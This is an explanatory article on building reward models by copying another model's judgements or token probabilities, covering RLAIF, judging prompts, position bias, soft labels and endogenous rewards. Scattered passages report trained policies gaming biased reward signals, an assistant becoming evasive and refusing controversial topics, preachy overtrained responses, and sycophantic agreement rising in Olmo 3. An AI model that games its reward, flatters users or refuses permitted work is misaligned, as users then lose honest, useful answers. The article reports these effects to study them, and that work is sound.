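# Training reward models on another model's outputs instead of human preferences

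## What a reward model is, and three ways to build one by copying another model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number rating how good the answer is. Developers use these ratings to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

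In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Another language model can also supply the choices, or the score itself. Either way, the developer is copying a model rather than a group of annotators.

### From human comparisons to a score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described an early full version of training a reward model on human preferences. They sampled four continuations of each prompt from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and paid annotators to pick the best one. They had first tried asking for numerical grades, but people could not give consistent ones. For simple changes of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned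 model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarisation, they used 60,000 comparisons.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which says that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

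Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. If the network puts one answer a point ahead, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the annotator agrees and 1.31 when the annotator does not.

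A reward model is usually a language model with a small alteration. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a pretrained model processes the prompt and answer, and a linear layer maps its internal vector at the last position to a single number. Training uses pairs of answers, but the finished network scores each answer on its own.

Pairwise data can only determine the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a preference label (a record of which of two answers is better) doesn't show whether both answers are bad. This is true whether a human or a model supplies the label.

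### What the policy does with the score

A policy that chases the score alone tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a fixed starting model, the anchor policy. The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

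KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another (the order of the two matters), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because annotators judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

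This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign, so that the task is to minimise the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log\big[\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$. The quantity in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, since it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the new distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

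$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the anchor policy gives answer A with probability 90% and answer B with 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The trained policy gives B about 45% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The reward only reweights answers the anchor policy could already write, so an answer with zero probability under the anchor policy stays at zero however high its score.

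Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the same equation backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. They used this to train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The equation also has a use for copying. Any finished language model, set beside an anchor policy, implies a reward that would have produced it. This is an implicit reward: a score that comes from token probabilities, with no separate scoring head.

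### Distillation, and why soft targets carry more

Knowledge distillation, the standard way to copy a model, trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs and uses no reward. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its usual form, for classifiers. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give only the correct class for each image. A trained teacher instead supplies a probability for every class. These probabilities, called soft targets, also carry information about the wrong answers. For an image of a BMW, the teacher might give a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Two handwritten 2s have the same hard label, but the teacher might give one of them a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and the reverse for the other.

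Numbers that small barely affect the training loss, so Hinton and colleagues softened them with a temperature $T$. If the teacher's raw output for class $i$ is $z_i$, the soft target is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T = 20$, a class that was a million times less likely than the top one becomes half as likely, and a class that was a billion times less likely becomes a bit over a third as likely. The student trains at the same temperature, then returns to $T=1$ for use. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on hard labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets.

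In a further test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 when shown other digits. This is useful for compression, but it also means that choosing the examples carefully may not be enough to control what a copy learns.

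Preference labels lose information in the same way that hard class labels do, because "A is better" can mean much better or only slightly better. When the judge is a language model, the reward model can instead be trained on the probabilities the judge gives to the tokens "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to one, as Xiao and Zhu describe. One query to a model can therefore provide more information than one label from an annotator, but the extra information is about the model's preferences, which people may not share.

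### Two things called a "reference model"

The literature uses "reference" in two senses. Rafailov and colleagues call the model in the KL penalty the reference policy, and Xiao and Zhu likewise use "reference model" for the frozen starting model, which they list among the networks that RLHF requires. In work on copying, "reference" means whatever the policy should imitate. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares rollouts with model answers called "reference trajectories". From here on, *reference model* means the model whose judgements or outputs the reward copies, and *anchor policy* means the model in the KL penalty.

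The anchor policy usually keeps the policy close to its original behavior, while the reward draws it towards the reference model. But if the reward is $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{copied}}/\pi_{\text{anchor}})$, where $\pi_{\text{copied}}$ is the reference model, the anchor policy cancels out of the closed-form solution, and the best policy is the reference model itself.

One model can also fill both roles. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher as the reference model in the KL penalty and adds a separate reward. The solution is the teacher's distribution tilted towards higher-reward answers, and the paper's stated aim is to improve on the teacher.

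### Three routes

| Route | Access to the reference model | What counts as "good" | Where people still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Text is enough; probabilities allow soft labels | The answer it picks when asked to compare | Written principles and judging instructions; choice of prompts |
| Token probabilities | Its probabilities for text it did not write, from the weights or an interface that exposes them | Text it would be likely to write | Choice of prompts and of the model to copy |
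| Discriminator | Samples of its text | Text that resembles its own | Choice of the model to copy; sometimes human rankings and reference answers |

All three routes also depend indirectly on people, because the reference model was trained on human writing and, in most cases, on human feedback.

The label route changes the pipeline the least. As Liu and colleagues describe it, this route replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does, and keeps everything else the same. This is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which people wrote the principles and a model applied them.

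The probability route has more requirements. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) assumes access to the teacher's probabilities on text the student has written, and a token vocabulary shared by the two models, which excludes many pairings across model families. Some versions need less. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student produced. The reward for a token is that number minus the student's own log-probability, so it is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same per-token reward from a KL divergence between student and teacher, which makes this kind of distillation a form of reinforcement learning. Other versions, including one called endogenous reward,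 drop the student's term and score text from the reference model alone. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the fact that every language model defines a reward in this way, though as its title suggests, that reward is not necessarily a good one.

What a model is likely to write can differ from what it picks as better. Rafailov and colleagues note that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes to correct them, though nobody wants it to make them. A model of human code will give those mistakes some probability because they are common. A reward based on raw probabilities will credit them accordingly, whereas the same model may well catch the bug when prompted to compare two programs.

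The discriminator method needs only text from the model being copied, so it works even when that model is behind a closed interface. It scores an answer by how closely it resembles that model's text. Dou and colleagues, who built POLAR, present this as an advantage because it requires no fixed idea of what a good answer is. They still use human preferences in a second stage, where annotators rank answers.

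### Why developers copy

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is that they are cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, excluding the costs of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labelling model. Lambert's figures for 2026 are $1 to more than $10 for a human preference and less than a cent for one from a model such as GPT-4o. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons for summarisation, which at Lambert's prices would cost at least $60,000 from people and less than $600 from a model.

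Labeling speed also matters because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times and had to pause policy training whenever the annotators fell behind. Using a model to label on demand removes most of that waiting.

A single model with a fixed prompt will also agree with itself more often than people agree with one another. On four-way choices, where guessing gives 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. But Lambert's rule of thumb is a reason not to read too much into the model's consistency: human data has high noise and low bias, and synthetic preference data has the reverse. Noise averages out as labels accumulate,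 but bias remains, and a policy in training will exploit it.

The last reason is that annotators cannot judge some tasks well. The summarisers in the 2019 experiments learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If annotators take shortcuts like that with a short summary, they will take worse ones with a long proof or a large program. Automatic checkers can replace annotators where an answer is verifiably right or wrong, but as Liu and colleagues observe, they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone. A strong model seems the natural judge of what the checkers cannot assess, but people who could not judge the answers are poorly placed to evaluate the model's judgments.

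Whether copying is worthwhile depends on three questions. Which of the reference model's biases, errors and habits pass into the reward, and then into the policy? If the aim is to make one model behave like another, what does a reward model add that plain distillation does not? What do human comparisons contain that no copy of a model can supply?

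## Collecting preference labels from a reference model and training on them

To copy a model through its preference labels, a developer samples pairs of answers, writes instructions for judging them, and has the reference model judge each pair in both orders. The developer then converts the reference model's token probabilities into a label between 0 and 1, trains a reward model to predict those labels, and trains the policy against the reward model. This differs from RLHF only in the judging, which involves many small decisions. In one set of experiments, the wording of the judging prompt mattered more than whether the labels came from people or from a model.

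### From Constitutional AI to a direct comparison with human labels

The method grew out of a problem at Anthropic, where annotators who compared answers to harmful requests had rewarded evasion. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those annotators with a language model and 16 written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They trained their reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

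Before any reinforcement learning, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" has a helpful-only assistant criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tunes a model on the rewrites. This gives the policy a better starting point and leaves less for reinforcement learning to discover by trial and error.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants and, at a given level of helpfulness, judged the AI-labelled one less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. It was also almost never evasive. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the human harmlessness labels were collected before that instruction was introduced. Part of the gap therefore reflects the change in instructions rather than a better labeller. The method still has an advantage, since a developer can rewrite a principle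 and relabel automatically, whereas changing annotators' instructions means paying for new labels.

*Constitutional AI* changed too many things at once to show whether AI labels are as good as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, changed only the labeller. They took answer pairs that people had already compared and had PaLM 2 Large, the largest PaLM 2 model, label them too. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model, all starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the policies with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

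| Task | Result with human labels | Result with AI labels | Reward model's agreement with held-out human choices (human labels / AI labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Beats baseline 73% of the time | 71% | 79.3% / 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | Beats baseline 64% of the time | 63% | 76.0% / 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% of answers harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 72.1% / 69.7% |

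In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is a tie. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. Correcting for length cut their win rates against the baseline to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from length, but the two policies remained tied.

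The last column is surprising because the AI-labelled reward models were worse at predicting human choices, yet the policies trained with them did as well or better. One reason is that the test labels came from the same pool as the human-labelled reward models' training labels, which favoured those models. Accuracy also seems to be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. When Lee and colleagues tried two judging prompts on the summaries, the plainer one produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but evaluators preferred the other prompt's policy 59% of the time.

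The judge, PaLM 2 Large, was much larger than the policy. The experiment did not include a policy fine-tuned directly on the judge's summaries, so it does not show how much of the gain imitation alone would have produced.

### Choosing the answer pairs

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it trained on, which is the argument for sampling both answers in each pair from the policy itself. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the pairs and to start reinforcement learning, and suspected this helped because early rollouts would resemble the training pairs. The benefit fades as the policy changes, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

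Pairs of responses from other models offer more variety. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. They included several sizes of the same model family because otherwise a family's writing style might appear only in good answers or only in bad ones, and the reward model could learn to score the style.

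Two samples from the same policy can also be so similar that a label comparing them provides little information. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, increased the contrast in half of its main preference data by pairing answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The larger model's answer was marked as better without a judge. The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preference stage raised the average benchmark score from 70.1 to 72.7, even though imitating strong answers had stopped helping. Because these labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, they are wrong whenever the smaller model's answer is better.

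### Writing the judging prompt

The prompt that Lee and colleagues used has an introduction, optional worked examples, the pair to compare, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=" that makes the next token the verdict. They tested variants by checking how often the judge agreed with people:

- For summaries, a bare request to pick the better one gave 76.1% agreement. Detailed criteria gave 77.4%, and criteria plus written reasoning gave 78.0%.
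- Worked examples mostly hurt. With eight of them, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%.
- For harmlessness, two worked examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

No single prompt design worked best on every task, so a developer needs at least a few hundred human comparisons to choose a prompt, even if none of them go into training. The 78% also slightly overstates how well the judge agrees with people. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73–77% rate at which human annotators agree with one another, but they kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator was confident, which are presumably easier.

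Written principles let the developer define what makes one response better than another. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge saw the conversation, two responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each pair. A typical principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Drawing from several principles made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single one. When the trained policy became preachy and accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage over-reaction, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve.

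A model can also write the principles. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had GPT-4o write principles for each question before scoring the answers. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%, but rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to the correct verdict. The accuracy of a weaker judge, Gemma-2-27B, rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter needs the right answers, so some of that improvement came from information the judge did not supply.

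The prompt can ask for grades rather than a choice. In *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once so that it would hold them to the same standard. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these detailed grades and another on a single overall grade that GPT-4 gave each answer in isolation. On human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the first agreed with people 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. Either the separate criteria or the side-by-side view could explain the difference, since the experiment changed both.

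### Asking in both orders

Language models that compare two answers tend to favour one because of its position. Lee and colleagues asked three sizes of PaLM 2 to compare each pair of summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The large model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 18% of pairs, the small model on 21% and the extra-small on 56%. Random choices would do this on 50% of pairs, but would split evenly between the two positions. When the extra-small model picked the same position twice, it was the second one 99% of the time, so this was a bias and not just noise. The large model picked the first position in 94% of such cases.

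Averaging the results from the two orders removes most of the position bias. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, for an average of 0.7. In log-odds, the scale the Bradley-Terry model uses, these probabilities are 1.39 and 0.41, which average to 0.90, or a probability of 0.71. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, 0.71 is the exact correction, and the simple average of 0.7 is close enough.

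The second query doubles the cost, although the $0.06 per AI label estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* already includes both queries. A cheaper option is to show each pair once in random order. Position bias then averages out over the whole dataset but still affects individual labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues combine the two ideas by sampling several judgments, shuffling the answers each time, and adding up the scores.

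Swapping the order of the two answers and averaging the results corrects only biases that depend on position. If the judge favors long answers or a certain tone, that bias remains after averaging because it applies to the same answer in either position.

### Hard labels, soft labels and written reasoning

The developer can train on the average of 0.7 as a soft label or round it to a hard one. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when their judge gave a verdict without reasoning first. They suspect this is because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that when it put 70% on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Soft labels would not have this benefit if the judge's probabilities were unrelated to its accuracy. If the judge's interface returns only text, the developer has to use hard labels, numerical grades or repeated sampling.

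Asking the judge to reason first usually improves its verdicts, and the gain can be large for small models. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on pairs from UltraFeedback in *Generative Reward Models*. Its verdicts matched the recorded label 52% of the time without reasoning, barely above chance, and 68% of the time with reasoning and a majority vote over 32 samples.

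However, reasoning tends to destroy the soft label. Once the judge has written "A is better", the probability of the token "A" is close to 1, even if the two responses were almost equally good. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without limits, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, so the narrower range discards nearly all the information except which response won. It probably works because it shrinks the harmlessness scores relative to both the KL penalty and the helpfulness scores, which had no such limit.

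Sampling the reasoning several times can restore some gradation, because the share of votes, such as seven out of ten, serves as a soft label. The evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain from averaging five samples, but when Lee and colleagues used 16 samples at a temperature of 1, agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 72.8%, perhaps because random sampling produced worse reasoning. The technique looks more promising for judges trained for it, like the DeepSeek judge described below.

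Sampling a judge repeatedly averages out its randomness but not its biases. To reduce those, a developer needs several different judges, and only the biases they don't share will cancel. In one test, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three people evaluate a policy on the same 266 pairs. The policy's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude and 64.3% according to the people. Averaging the two models' win rates would have given a result further from the human one than GPT-4's alone.

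### What the fitted reward model learns, bias included

With a soft label $q$ for answer A, the reward model's loss on a pair depends only on the score gap $\Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q.$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so the best gap is the judge's log-odds, $\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For the label of 0.7, that is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A hard label sets $q = 1$ and has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only other pairs, the network's limits or stopping training early then limit the gap.

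Now suppose the judge favors a style that only A has, such as confident prose with bullet points. If the style adds 0.4 to the judge's log-odds for A, the total becomes 1.25 and the label rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this effect, because A has the style in either position. The reward model fits the new label as easily as the old one and scores A 1.25 higher than B.

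The same holds across a whole dataset. Write $u(y)$ for the quality the developer wants to measure, and let $s(y)$ be 1 if the answer has the favoured style and 0 if not. The judge's log-odds are then

$$\big[u(A) - u(B)\big] + 0.4\,\big[s(A) - s(B)\big],$$

and the scores $r(y) = u(y) + 0.4\,s(y)$ reproduce every label perfectly. Nothing in the loss separates the two terms. The bias drops out only when both answers have the style or neither does, so a developer who matches pairs for style prevents the labels from teaching it, provided they know which style to look for. If the style is the judge's own way of writing, the result is teacher preference bias, a trained judge's tendency to favour answers by the model that labelled its data.

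In one sense, more labels make the effect of the judge's bias worse. Suppose the judge gives hard labels and chooses A in 78% of pairs like this one. With 100 such labels, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.24, so a bias of 0.4 in the log-odds is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.024, and the reward model learns the bias almost exactly.

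The error grows during reinforcement learning. In the closed-form solution for the best policy, an extra 0.4 of reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.4/\beta}$, which is about 2.2 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 55 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Human annotators are biased too, and the same algebra applies to them. But their biases partly differ from one annotator to another, while a single judge repeats its own on every pair. A reward model may also fail to learn some of the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Neither point offers much protection against a judge's consistent preference for a style. Correcting that preference requires information from outside the judge, and Liu, Shi and Sun cite recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

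### Reinforcement learning, with or without the reward model

The last step, training the policy, is the same as with human labels, and training for too long causes familiar problems. *Constitutional AI* reported that overtrained policies became harsh when answering harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

With an AI judge, the reward model is optional, because the judge can score each rollout itself. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a grade from 1 to 10 and took the average of the ten grades, weighted by the probability of each:

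$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y).$$

The reward was this result, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% when a reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the version without a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpful dialogue, the method beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

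Lee and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because this method avoids the information loss of copying the judge into a second network, and because the judge does not become outdated as the policy changes. Grading one answer at a time also eliminates position bias, which was severe in this judge. Mahan and colleagues describe another way to skip the separate reward model. The judge compares each rollout with a fixed baseline answer, and the log-odds that it prefers the rollout serve as the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry equation solved for the difference in reward.

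The main reason to keep the reward model is to save compute. A judge that scores directly must run on every rollout, so these experiments used a small one. Labeling a dataset requires running the judge only once, so the developer can use a much bigger model. Bigger judges agree with people more often (on summaries, 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 and 78.0% for the largest).

### Open datasets of AI labels

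Few researchers outside large companies could afford to collect human preferences at scale. UltraFeedback contains 340,025 answer pairs graded by GPT-4, and Cui and colleagues released it with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM. When they trained the model on GPT-4's grades alone, it agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, on average across four human-labelled datasets. When they added human comparisons from three of those sources, the average rose to 71.0%. Almost all of the improvement came on those three, while agreement on the fourth went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human data therefore seems to have helped the model learn about particular tasks and annotators rather than people's preferences in general.

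On 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59–61% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55–58%). Reinforcement learning against UltraRM raised a policy's average win rate from 53% to 70%, but the evaluator was GPT-4, which had also supplied the labels. When people judged a smaller sample of 266 pairs, the average win rate was similar, but their results differed widely from GPT-4's on some sets of prompts. The policy's win rate on one set was 68% when people judged and 57% when GPT-4 did, while on another it was 46% with people and 61% with GPT-4.

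Later researchers often treat UltraFeedback's labels as the correct answers. In tests by Mahan and colleagues, trained reward models matched 73–74% of held-out labels, compared with 68% for the untrained judge with reasoning. These percentages measure how well each model predicts GPT-4's labels. The dataset was still in use in late 2025, when the paper *When Data is the Algorithm* compared it with four other open preference datasets. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback raised its average on one group of standard benchmarks from 45.4 to 48.4, slightly less than the best of the other four datasets.

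### What developers reported using in 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3 has the fullest public recipe. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its preference data consists of 125,000 pairs labelled by authorship, which assumes the bigger model's response is better, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning that it goes along with the user when it shouldn't, more than doubled during the preference stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the authorship pairs alone.

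Olmo 3's developers also used a language model as a direct judge during reinforcement learning. When they trained only on instruction-following tasks with automatic checks, chat quality fell as scores on those checks rose. *Olmo 3* credits the judge's reward with keeping chat responses well formed in the final mixture.

In research published by DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the judge itself. They started from Gemma-2-27B and had it write principles and a critique before grading. They first fine-tuned it on judgments that matched known preferences, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for ranking the best answer first and −1 otherwise. To score an answer, they sampled several critiques and added up the grades, using a second, small reward model to filter out poor critiques. The known preferences came from existing datasets, so a judge trained this way carries the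 biases of the people or models that labelled them.

Anthropic still uses AI labels, but combines them with other training methods. It had earlier said that Claude, its assistant, learned harmlessness from AI feedback alone, with no human data on the subject. In January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic did not say how much of this data it uses. A 2026 research post from Anthropic describes aligning Claude using synthetic documents, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments.

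Outside developers have apparently used Claude as a judge without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of running more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude graded answers against a rubric in some of these exchanges, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic based the accusation on account metadata and coordinated traffic, but did not say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks.

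## Reading a reward from the reference model's token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write. To turn those probabilities into a reward, a developer runs the reference model over the policy's answer, reads off the probability of each token and adds up the logarithms. This requires no preference labels, judging prompt or reward model training. But the score measures how likely the reference model is to write the answer, which is not the same as how good the answer is.

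### Two ways to turn probabilities into a score

The simpler score is the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{prob}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{copied}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This needs only one model.

The other score, the log-ratio, compares two models. It is the implicit reward from the closed-form solution, with the reference model in the place of the best policy and without the term that depends only on the prompt:

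$$r_{\text{ratio}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The missing term does not affect the preferences or the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in log-ratio form.

A model's log-probability and the log-ratio between two models can score the same answer very differently. Suppose a pretrained model reproduces a common programming bug 5% of the time, and a later version tuned on preferences does so 1% of the time. The log-ratio of the tuned model to the pretrained one is $\log(0.01/0.05) = -1.6$ for the buggy code and about $+0.04$ for the clean code, so it reflects what the tuning changed. If the tuning had left the bug at 5%, the log-ratio would be zero for both pieces of code, whereas the log-probability would still favour the clean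 code because it is more common.

The log-ratio and the log-probability also lead to different policies. The log-ratio with a matching KL penalty leads back to the reference model, whereas putting the log-probability into the closed-form solution gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \pi_{\text{copied}}^{1/\beta}$. If one model is both the anchor policy and the reference model, this is the model's own distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, training raises the first to 77% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

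### From logits to an endogenous reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that using the log-probability as a reward has a theoretical basis. They derive it from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and call it the endogenous reward because it is already inside the model.

The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function $Q(s,a)$ gives the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. The "soft" version adds a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping choices random. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$.

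A language model picks tokens by the same formula, with its logits (the raw outputs before they become probabilities) in place of $Q$. Inverse soft Q-learning, the method that Li, Xu and colleagues build on, looks for the Q-function whose policy makes the expert's recorded text most probable. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so the trained logits already solve this problem.

To get from $Q$ to a reward, define the value of a state as

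$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Since $Q$ counts the reward for the current token plus the value of the state it leads to, subtracting that value leaves the reward. This subtraction is the inverse soft Bellman operator:

$$r_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{copied}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

Adding up the rewards over the answer makes the intermediate values cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so

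$$\sum_t r_t = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{copied}}(y \mid x) + V(x).$$
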